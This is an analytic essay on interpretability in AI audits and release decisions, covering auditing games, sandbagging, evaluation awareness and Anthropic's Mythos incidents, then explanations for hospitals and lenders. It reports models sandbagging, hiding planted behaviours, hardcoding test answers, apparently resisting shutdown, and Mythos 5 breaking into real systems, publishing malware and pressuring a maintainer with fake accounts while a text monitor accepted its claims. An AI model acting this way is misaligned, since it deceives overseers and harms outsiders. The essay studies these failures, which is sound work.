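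The three successful teams had the model's weights and its training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. This result doesn't show how much access to the model's activations helped, because the successful teams could also search the training data for clues. Marks and colleagues also introduced a purely behavioural technique in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. A model that has learned to hide information as an assistant may reveal it in another role.

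A later game, run mainly by the UK's AI Security Institute, went much worse for the auditors. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could. This would make a dangerous model look harmless. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three harmless ones with odd habits that might arouse suspicion. A blue team of similar size had 160 person-hours to tell them apart by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes trained to detect deception. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly judged all three harmless models to be sandbagging.

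The probes did better than the behavioural methods and correctly flagged one sandbagging model across many tasks. They also reacted to the harmless models' unusual behaviours, so the blue team didn't know when to trust them. In a second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could retrain the models. Training on a single correct example from a test was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance. It sometimes improved the harmless models as well, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Retraining, the most effective method, required access to the weights but didn't involve interpreting them. Taylor and colleagues caution that the red team trained the models directly to perform poorly. A model that reasoned its way to sandbagging might reveal this in its chain of thought, though it might also be better at resisting attempts to expose it.

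People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human team with an AI agent and ran the game thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

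With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool, which was purely behavioural, raised this to 58.0%. A second model wrote many varied text openings, and the agent read how the model under investigation continued them. Tools that used the model's internals helped much less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on the models with the more effective training against confession.

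Internal tools helped the agent find some things it missed with chat alone. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI policy. It succeeded in 14 attempts with activation oracles, but in 15 with the best behavioural tools.

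The agent often had the evidence but failed to use it. Some models cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into their code. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a better investigator might have made the connection. Still, premise 4 is about what people, or the AI agents working for them, can do with the information, so a tool whose output they can't interpret doesn't satisfy it.

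Behavioural audits may succeed partly because models write down their reasoning. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that make clinical decisions and had an agent try to identify them. When the agent used only behavioural methods, its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the model mentioned the bias in its chain of thought. Behavioural audits could become harder if newer models write down less of their reasoning.

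### Faults that nobody planted

Planted faults may also make internal tools look better than they are. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied strange behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B was explaining a piece of code and gave the wrong range for a random number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The model had apparently relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic.

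Karvonen and colleagues collected many such cases and used another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Sometimes it was given only the conversation, and sometimes it could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions overall; they helped in some cases and misled it in others.

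The researchers suggest that the same kinds of tool had worked in auditing games because a planted secret tends to show up in the activations but not in the prompt. If gold shows up in the activations during a conversation about gardening, an auditor has a clue. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually in the prompt already, so seeing it in the activations adds little. The auditor needs to know which part of the prompt caused the behaviour, and the tools rarely reveal this. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered.

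This test was demanding in one respect, because Opus could read activations but not edit them, and researchers normally check causal claims by making edits. Karvonen and colleagues ruled out edits because they would have come too close to running the experiment whose result Opus was supposed to predict. In practice, anyone with access to the model could change the prompt and see the result. Internal evidence matters most when no such check is available, for example when a developer wants to know whether a model behaved well because of an unstated suspicion that it was being tested. These tools failed on questions with known answers, which is a reason to distrust their answers in cases that can't be checked this way.

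### Nanda's objection

*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) argues that people make an "isolated demand for rigor" when they turn to interpretability because behavioural tests can't rule out deception, without asking whether interpretability can. Nanda once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards. That view is attractive because a deceptive model can say whatever people want to hear, but faking the processing behind its words should be much harder.

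He thinks interpretability can't reliably rule out deception, at least with anything like current methods. The tools make errors, and superposition makes their results harder to trust. Even without those problems, an auditor who found no sign of deception would have to show that she hadn't missed it. If she understood 99% of a model, the deception could be in the remaining 1%. She might also be looking for the pattern that deception produced in an earlier model, when deception in the new model produces a different one.

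Orgad and colleagues write that alignment "cannot be fully established without interpretability", because it concerns what a model is trying to achieve as well as what it does. This is compatible with Nanda's view, since interpretability could be necessary for proof and still not provide it. Someone who accepts both claims should conclude that nobody can currently prove a highly capable model safe, which is close to what Nanda believes about systems far more intelligent than people. He is less confident about what might happen if large numbers of advanced AI systems worked on the problem. For the less powerful systems that come first, he thinks finding deception with medium reliability would be very useful.

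A commenter on Nanda's post argued that experiments on research models understate the advantage of examining internals. Companies work hard to make a commercial model's outputs sound friendly and harmless, so they may be more misleading than the outputs of a model trained for one experiment. The internals would then be more trustworthy by comparison, provided that developers keep internal checks out of training. The idea is plausible, but the AuditBench results give it little support, because internal tools did worst on the models trained most effectively not to reveal their hidden behaviours.

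### Whether imperfect checks add up

Nanda proposes combining many imperfect checks, including checks of the model's internals, so that each may catch what the others miss. How well this works depends heavily on whether the checks fail on the same models.

If behavioural tests miss 40% of dangerous models, an internal check also misses 40%, and their errors are independent, then both would miss the same 16% of dangerous models (0.4 × 0.4). A third independent check with the same miss rate would reduce this to 6.4%, so the three together would catch nearly 94%.

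Now suppose that half of all dangerous models are easy to catch, so that each check misses 10% of them, and half are hard, so that each check misses 70%. Each check still misses 40% overall, but two checks now both miss 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 25%. With three checks the figure is about 17%, nearly three times as high as before. In the worst case, every check misses the same models, and the figure stays at 40% however many checks the developer adds.

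AuditBench suggests that some models are hard to audit with any method. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% on the easiest models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. One result favoured Nanda's proposal. When given transcripts from an automated tester called Petri, the agent succeeded in 41 of 64 attempts to identify models that agree with users' mistakes, compared with 17 using chat alone. But with the transcripts it recognised models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 attempts, down from 60 with chat alone.

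Although the agent could still chat as before, it got worse at spotting the animal-welfare models because it spent its effort on leads from the transcripts. The multiplication above assumes that adding a second check doesn't weaken the first, which may not hold for a single investigator with limited time. Separate investigators, each with their own method, would come closer to meeting that assumption.

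More checks also produce more false alarms. If two checks each wrongly flag 10% of safe models, and their errors are independent, a developer who blocks a release whenever either check raises an alarm will block 19% of safe models. With three such checks, the figure is 27%. The false alarm rate of a single check can also be far higher than 10%, as when Taylor's blue team accused every harmless model it was given. A developer can block fewer safe models by treating an alarm as a reason to investigate instead of an automatic veto, but only if somebody has the time to investigate and the authority to hold up the release in the meantime.

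## How evidence from inside models has figured in release decisions

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that safety evaluations inform whether a model is ready to deploy, and defines them as tests of whether the model did the right thing with a given input. When the company calls one model safer than another, it means the model scored better on a set of these tests. The main evidence for a release is therefore behavioural. Evidence from inside models has mostly been used to check the tests, particularly whether a model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested.

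### Suppressing the idea of a test

An early case is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. The model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so it might have scored well because it behaved well in general, or only because it thought somebody was checking.

Anthropic used steering to test whether a model's behaviour depended on recognising that it was being tested. Its researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that represented being tested, suppressed them while the model ran, and measured its behaviour again. The rate of misaligned behaviour reportedly rose from 0% to roughly 8%.

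A rise like that suggests that some of the good behaviour depended on recognising the test. Tests of this kind put a model in situations designed to tempt it, so the result doesn't mean that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 8% of the time in ordinary use. The 8% could also understate or overstate the effect of recognising the test. Suppressing a direction may remove only part of the model's recognition, in which case the full effect would be larger. It may also disturb other processing, since one direction can have several functions, as Hewitt found, and the model might then behave worse for reasons unrelated to recognising the test. Researchers can check for this by suppressing unrelated directions by the same amount and seeing whether behaviour worsens as much.

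Anthropic released the model anyway. The experiment was a reason to trust its clean scores less, and Anthropic repeated the method on later models.

### Mythos Preview

About six months later, Anthropic did restrict a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, says the company offered the model only to partners that maintain important software, for defensive security work. It did so because the model, in testing, had found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic notes that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing catastrophic risks, didn't require the restriction.

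The same card includes a long study of the model's internals. Anthropic monitored activations across many training transcripts, examined what was active when the model took destructive actions or covered up wrongdoing, and again suppressed the model's representation of being tested. According to the LessWrong post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the study found that the model recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without showing any sign of this in its written reasoning.

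Some of the features that Anthropic studied represented transgression. A feature like this might be active because the model has detected that its next step breaks a rule, or only because the transcript contains many passwords and refused permissions. Its activity alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but researchers can help distinguish them by strengthening the feature. If that makes the model less likely to break the rule, the feature probably does more than track the topic.

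Alongside these findings, Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had trained, by essentially all available measures. It rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low, though higher than for earlier models. A reader could learn what the company decided and why without reading the study of the model's internals.

Anthropic did make one decision about this model on alignment grounds. For the first time, it held a 24-hour review before letting its staff use an early version widely, because it worried that the model might damage internal systems. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviours emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use. They came from long runs on networked systems, and such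 runs are hard to reproduce in a day. The institute concludes that staged deployment and live monitoring should matter more than testing before deployment. Better tools for reading activations alone wouldn't have solved this problem, because a reviewer can only read activations from situations that someone has set up.

### Mythos 5

In June, Anthropic released its next large model in two forms with the same weights. It put Fable 5 on general release with safeguards that block work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and gave vetted partners Mythos 5, which lacks those safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair says the company did this because of the model's powerful capabilities.

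The card's summary also reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that Anthropic's analyses of the model's internals indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. If that is right, the model needs different training or tighter controls. Clearer instructions might have been enough if it hadn't known the actions were forbidden.

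Anthropic also studied grader awareness, a model's recognition that its work will be scored. Grader awareness increased during training and was lower in settings that resembled real use. When the researchers steered against it, the model communicated differently in coding tasks. Evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading were common, and the model didn't always put them into words.

Anthropic still judged the risk from misalignment to be low, but noted that general release had created new ways for harm to occur. It later investigated several cases in which its models had broken into real systems, including one involving Mythos 5, and wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company had known about the recklessness and had evidence that the model recognised it as wrong, but this did not show how far the model would go in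 an untested situation.

### The 43 per cent

In November 2026, Anthropic reported how often awareness of being tested affected its newest model's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means the readings from the tools show no sign of test awareness. Scores from 2 to 5 mean the evidence is weak, or the awareness is present but unconnected to the model's actions. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice.

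Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Mythos 5.2 may have recognised a test in more than 43% of transcripts, since a model can notice a test without changing its behaviour.

cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of what the awareness did to the model's behaviour. The 43% counts choices that the readings link to test awareness, but it doesn't show whether those choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made, or by how much. A reader who wants to correct the audit's results for test awareness needs both.

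An example with invented numbers shows how much test awareness could distort an audit. Suppose an audit of 10,000 transcripts finds misbehaviour in 100, or 1%, and test awareness shaped a choice in 4,300. If awareness prevented all misbehaviour in those 4,300, the 100 cases all came from the other 5,700, a rate of about 1.8%. If the model would have misbehaved at that rate throughout without test awareness, the audit understated the problem by a little under half. But awareness might arise mainly where the model is most likely to misbehave. If the model would otherwise have misbehaved in 10% of the 4,300, that would add 430 cases and bring the true rate to 5.3%. If awareness sometimes made the model behave worse, the true rate could be below 1%.

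An outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Fable 5.2, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.2, in a coding environment where it could cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and it relied on a single environment that was quite obviously a trap. peralice also told the model that it was being tested, which is different from the model privately suspecting it.

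The effect may depend on what the model thinks the test is for. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated didn't change its performance significantly, but telling it the correct or an incorrect objective shifted its performance substantially, in opposite directions. This is compatible with peralice's result, because peralice's sentence mentioned a test and also stated that the benchmark measured behaviour. The two results also support cheema's complaint, since a count of transcripts affected by test awareness combines the model's correct and incorrect guesses about the test's purpose.

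Mythos 5.2 was released in the same two forms as its predecessor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment is still low. He also calls the company's judgements about risk categories "a function of vibes". In his account, Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides whether the new model has crossed a threshold, which he thinks usually leads to good decisions. But without a rule connecting the data to the decision, nobody outside the company can work out how the 43% figure affected the decision, or how 60% would have affected it.

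### Explaining the break-ins

In 2026, internal evidence was used for a different purpose, to explain incidents that had already happened. Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library, then used credentials leaked by a security company's scanner to access the company's database.

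Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the systems it was working with were simulated. In July, Anthropic largely accepted these statements and reported that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

Most of the evidence for the new view was behavioural. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed the moment just before the model committed to its plan, adding signs that the environment was real. The model then said that its target might be real in about 88% of replays,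 up from about 11%, but it took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time with or without the added signs. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet made it abandon its original route.

Anthropic then looked for doubts that the model hadn't written down. One tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. It detected words of uncertainty such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. Anthropic also ran natural language autoencoders over the 234 actions where the model explicitly called the environment simulated. For 44 of them (19%), the resulting description indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding text didn't mention that possibility.

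The first difference is small. The second result would be more informative if we knew how often the same tool describes a simulated environment as real, because natural language autoencoders sometimes make things up. Fresh copies of the model didn't judge about a fifth of the incoming evidence to be real, but that fifth doesn't provide the comparison because all of it came from the same incident.

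A third result is even harder to interpret. Researchers interrupted Mythos 5 and asked about its situation. For 103 of 2,430 answers that called its actions harmless, the tool for reading the model's internal state gave descriptions of rationalising, such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument that the environment was simulated, so the tool may only have described that text.

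Anthropic ran a check of this kind on another model in the incidents, an internal research model of similar ability. The model often wrote that it wouldn't act against real targets and then carried on with its task. Ten of 210 such answers produced a reliable signal of rationalising, while none did among the answers in which the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. How encouraging this result is depends on how many answers were in the second group. If there were only 15, a signal that appears in 1 answer in 21 would be absent from all of them about half the time by chance.

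Anthropic calls the readings for Mythos 5 "inconclusive on their own". It places most trust in the chain of thought and in answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This ranking is reasonable given the current tools, but uncomfortable because the chain of thought had misled Anthropic in July. It also misled an automated monitor that Anthropic later tried on the transcripts, which caught the other incidents but accepted Mythos 5's argument that nothing real was at stake.

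Anthropic responded to the incidents by adding tests to its pre-release process, hardening its test environments and setting requirements for partners who run models without the usual safeguards. One of the new tests has no permitted solution. All of these steps make sense on the behavioural evidence alone.

### Two readings of the newer models

A separate incident took place during cybersecurity tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

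The institute's investigation relied on the model's behaviour, its chain of thought and its answers to questions. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of earlier work that the model used to continue its task. These indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 then usually said, when asked, that an attack would do real harm, but it still attacked in every replay. When they added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

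The institute and Anthropic largely agree on these findings, and both describe reasoning biased towards finishing the task. They differ over why newer models do better. The institute ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was an alignment test, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say with confidence whether the models have become better behaved or better at spotting a test.

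Anthropic tentatively credits training for the improvement. Its September assessment found that biased reasoning had decreased across its released models, and that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced it further on a test kept separate from training. That experiment measured biased reasoning instead of attacks, so it supports only part of the explanation. The disagreement with the institute that XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes is fairly mild. The institute hasn't claimed that test awareness explains the improvement, and Anthropic is cautious about its own simulations. When Anthropic recreated its Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 still took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, down from about 80% for Mythos 5, and always after stating that the environment was simulated.

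Researchers could test Anthropic's explanation by suppressing Mythos 5.1's internal representation of being tested, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, and rerunning the institute's exercises. If attacks stayed near 0.3%, the explanation would look more plausible, but if they rose towards 60%, the institute's worry would be justified. The experiment requires editing the model's activations, which isn't possible with access only to its full chain of thought. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their own evidence, since chains of thought and answers both come from the model under investigation and it is unclear how to verify them.

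### The August 2026 Risk Report

System cards describe one model at a time, whereas Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes the company's overall argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A summary on a personal blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

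The argument about misalignment consists of eight claims. The third is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, details of how it trained these models, and its alignment assessment. Internal evidence fits most naturally into the alignment assessment, because the system cards put it there. Other claims concern what the models could do covertly, how much harm known misalignment would cause, and whether safeguards would limit the damage.

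Internal evidence therefore seems to be one part of the alignment assessment, which is itself one support for one claim. It could still matter more than this suggests, because the assessment also depends on behavioural tests, whose results depend on whether the model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic lists the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes among the limitations of its argument. In an earlier risk report, Anthropic gave several reasons for thinking that a model couldn't undermine its own assessment, including "exploratory" interpretability work and tests of the model's ability to commit sabotage.

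METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, METR's main concern about the alignment assessment was evaluation awareness. METR answered "Uncertain" when asked to rate its agreement that Opus 4.6 couldn't hide misaligned goals.

Even a good internal check would have a limited effect on a release decision if it found nothing. Suppose a company thinks there is a 2% chance that its model is dangerously misaligned, and runs an internal check that misses 40% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. A clean result lowers the chance to about 0.9%, which probably would not change the decision. An alarm raises it to about 11%, which should delay the release until somebody has investigated. A company that runs many such checks should therefore expect most of them not to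 affect its release decisions.

### Other developers and outside evaluators

All of these cases come from Anthropic, and they are a poor guide to what other companies do. A company can use evidence from inside its models without publishing it, or publish it outside the documents that accompany a release.

OpenAI's study by Hsu and Arnesen uses behaviour to address the problem that Anthropic addresses with internal readings. It compares a model's decisions in tests with its decisions in real use, and OpenAI has begun to track the difference. This measures the direction and size of the gap, which cheema wanted from Anthropic, without the need to interpret activations. The method requires somebody to be using the model already, even if only inside the company, so it can't replace checks before any use. It also can't detect misbehaviour that is equally rare in both settings. OpenAI has separately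 said that it is investigating whether to monitor activations.

In Google DeepMind's clearest example, a model seemed to resist being shut down, and Nanda's team found the cause without using its interpretability tools. This is a reason not to judge a developer's caution by how much interpretability research it publishes, since an easier method that answers the question is usually the better choice.

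Outside evaluators depend on what developers let them see. When Apollo Research tested Meta's model Muse Spark, it found the highest rate of stated evaluation awareness it had encountered, and the model named Apollo and METR in its reasoning. Apollo could read this evidence in the model's text. If a model didn't write out such awareness, an evaluator without access to its activations would find it much harder to detect. Anthropic's agreement with METR for the incident investigation covers transcripts and interviews with employees who are allowed to share confidential information. This access is unusually broad, but the terms Anthropic describes don't mention activations.

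Outside evaluators can also lose access to models. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic paused some external cybersecurity evaluations after the incident at the AI Security Institute, and that the institute didn't get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. The pause may have been sensible while both organisations fixed their test environments, but it left people outside Anthropic with less evidence of any kind about the model whose improvement most needed explaining.

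### What would count as changing a decision

Anthropic has not publicly attributed any of these release decisions to an internal reading. It restricted Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 because of what they could do. The readings may still have influenced its decisions. Anthropic may have been ready to delay Mythos 5.2 if the results had been worse, but outsiders can't tell whether a company relied on acceptable results or ignored them. A company could remove this doubt by stating beforehand which result would stop a release, such as a rise in misbehaviour above some level when researchers suppress the model's awareness of being tested. Mowshowitz similarly wants to know what number would have crossed the threshold in Anthropic's biology tests.

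The readings have had more effect on confidence. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment gave a specific reason to doubt clean test scores, and the 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 extends that doubt to a much more capable model. There is no estimate of the effect on behaviour, however, so nobody can say how far to discount Mythos 5.2's scores. The readings from the break-ins also slightly strengthened Anthropic's case for withdrawing its July account of what Claude believed, but the replays alone would have been enough.

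The features for transgression in Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 have so far mostly illustrated a problem that was already visible in the models' actions. They would be more useful if a developer used them to stop an agent mid-task. When Mythos 5 claimed that its targets were simulated, a text-reading monitor accepted the claim. A monitor that read activations might have been less susceptible to it. Before relying on such a monitor, a developer would need to know how often the same features are active during legitimate security research.

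## Whether explanations help hospitals, lenders and other adopters decide

A hospital or bank that buys a model often knows less about it than its developer does, because the seller may not share the weights or training data. The buyer also has narrower questions. For example, a hospital choosing software to read scans mainly wants to know whether the software will work on its own patients.

Adopters may want explanations for three purposes. Before they buy a model, they want to check that it relies on sensible evidence. Once it is in use, their doctors or loan officers want to know when to overrule it. People affected by a decision want reasons for it. An explanation that serves one of these purposes can be useless for another.

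In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote takes a similarly practical view of opacity in medicine. He considers it a problem to the extent that it makes it harder to ensure that a model works beyond the data it was built on, or to get good decisions from doctors and models together.

### Choosing a model

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks adopters should avoid opaque models when the stakes are high. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues roughly as follows:

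1. People who make high-stakes decisions with a model need an accurate account of what it computes.
2. An explanation of a black box is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first, so it must sometimes be wrong.
3. A readable model needs no second model to explain it.
4. In most high-stakes uses, a readable model can be about as accurate as a black box.
5. Therefore, people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions.

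Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs, yet Rudin reports that it is no more accurate than three rules based on age and number of past crimes. More inputs also leave more room for mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-entry forms will contain at least one error.

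Readability can also improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. The team improved accuracy much more by interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

These examples involve tables of meaningful facts, such as ages and inspection dates. Rudin says that readable models do well on data like this, and that some kinds of readability can be built into image models too. But readable models aren't an option for a hospital that needs a language model to summarise patients' notes.

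Rudin's claim that explanations of black boxes must be wrong is too strong. An explanation can leave things out without saying anything false. "The model refused her a loan mainly because of missed payments" might be true even though nobody could calculate her score from it. The claim fits models built to imitate a black box better, because they can match its predictions while using different information. For example, an imitation of COMPAS might use race to predict scores that COMPAS itself calculates from age and criminal record, since all of these are correlated. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake in accusing COMPAS of depending on race. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies to critics like Rudin that even approximate explanations can help doctors understand a system and justify decisions they base on it.

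The philosopher Alex John London thinks that people who insist on explanations hold medical AI to a standard that medicine doesn't meet. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they prescribe lithium to stabilise mood although it is still unclear why it works. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed this was false. London concludes that when people understand the causes of a disease poorly, careful testing is a better guide than an explanation. Patients may die if a hospital chooses a less accurate model because it is readable.

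*Transparent AI* compares a diagnostic tool that is wrong 2% of the time and gives no explanations with a doctor who is wrong 15% of the time and can explain every decision. It suggests that most people would hesitate to trust the tool. Among 1,000 patients, the tool would make 20 mistakes and the doctor 150, so anyone who prefers the doctor should explain why the explanations justify 130 more mistakes.

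The comparison with drugs is imperfect because lithium is the same substance in every hospital, while a model's accuracy may depend on the make of scanner or on how staff fill in records. The supplier may also soon replace the model. London would therefore limit each model to the tasks it has been tested on, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would test it on varied data and compare it with current practice, and hospitals would keep checking it after adoption.

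That would catch many failures, but it could miss a shortcut present in all the data. For example, records from other hospitals might also have made asthma look protective in pneumonia patients. Critics of London's view add that accuracy in a test doesn't guarantee better care, since doctors may ignore a model they don't understand.

Maya Krishnan, another philosopher, questions whether interpretability is the right thing to ask for. Pedeferri (2021), in *Against Interpretability*, summarises her argument. The term has no clear meaning when applied to algorithms, and people mostly want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as fairness, which they might achieve in another way. Knowing what caused an output also doesn't tell them whether it was justified. If someone explained her answer by describing which of her neurons had fired, you still wouldn't know whether she had a good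 reason for it.

Krishnan's argument works well when an adopter knows what it is worried about. A bank that fears its model discriminates against women can check without looking inside the model, by comparing how often it refuses men and women who later prove equally able to repay similar loans elsewhere. The argument works less well for problems that nobody has thought of, such as the asthma rule, which doctors noticed only because they could read it. Krishnan says that her paper doesn't make a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

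London and Krishnan seem right that a hospital or bank choosing a model should give the most weight to how well it performs on the institution's own cases. Rudin's advice to use a readable model is sound when one performs about as well, because reading it may reveal a problem that the tests missed. When no readable model comes close, the adopter can still ask for evidence about the model's internal workings, but Orgad and colleagues point out that people outside the field often lack the expertise to use interpretability methods.

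Some large banks do have that expertise. Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat, two quantitative analysts at Barclays, have developed a method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026).

### Knowing when to overrule a model

Rudin gives a good example of how a readable model could help someone overrule it. COMPAS does not factor in how serious the current crime is, and many judges may not know this. A judge who could see the model's rules would know to consider the seriousness separately.

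In several experiments, seeing more of a model's workings didn't help people notice its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people, most of whom estimated the prices of flats with a model's help. Some saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw its formula, which in the simplest version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed amount. The formula was a completely faithful explanation because it was the model itself.

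People who saw the simple formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they were no better at following the model when they should have. One case was a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms raised the model's estimate by $700,000. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this estimate less than people who couldn't. In the final experiment, which had 800 participants, the gap was a little over a third of a standard deviation, based on the reported test statistics.

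The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the flat's odd layout. When they warned people that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, the gap largely disappeared. There was also no clear gap in the one experiment where people gave their own estimates before seeing the model.

The formula was useful to the researchers themselves, who chose the three-bathroom flat because they could see that the model would overvalue it. An expert checking a model before adoption can use a readable formula in this way, even if the formula hinders someone who has to judge one flat after another.

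In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had 1,626 people judge beer or book reviews, or answer law-school admission questions, with or without an AI's help. Each condition had about 100 people. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was roughly as accurate as an unaided person, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. When they also saw highlights of the words that most influenced the AI, they were right 88% of the time, which is not a meaningful difference.

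The average combines two opposite effects. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, explanations made people less accurate on beer reviews and law questions but about 5% more accurate on book reviews, perhaps because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes there.

The law questions provide little evidence about interpretability. A researcher wrote an argument for each possible answer without reference to how the AI had chosen, so such an explanation can't reveal a flaw in the AI's reasoning. The result is a warning about persuasive text, which language models now produce in large quantities.

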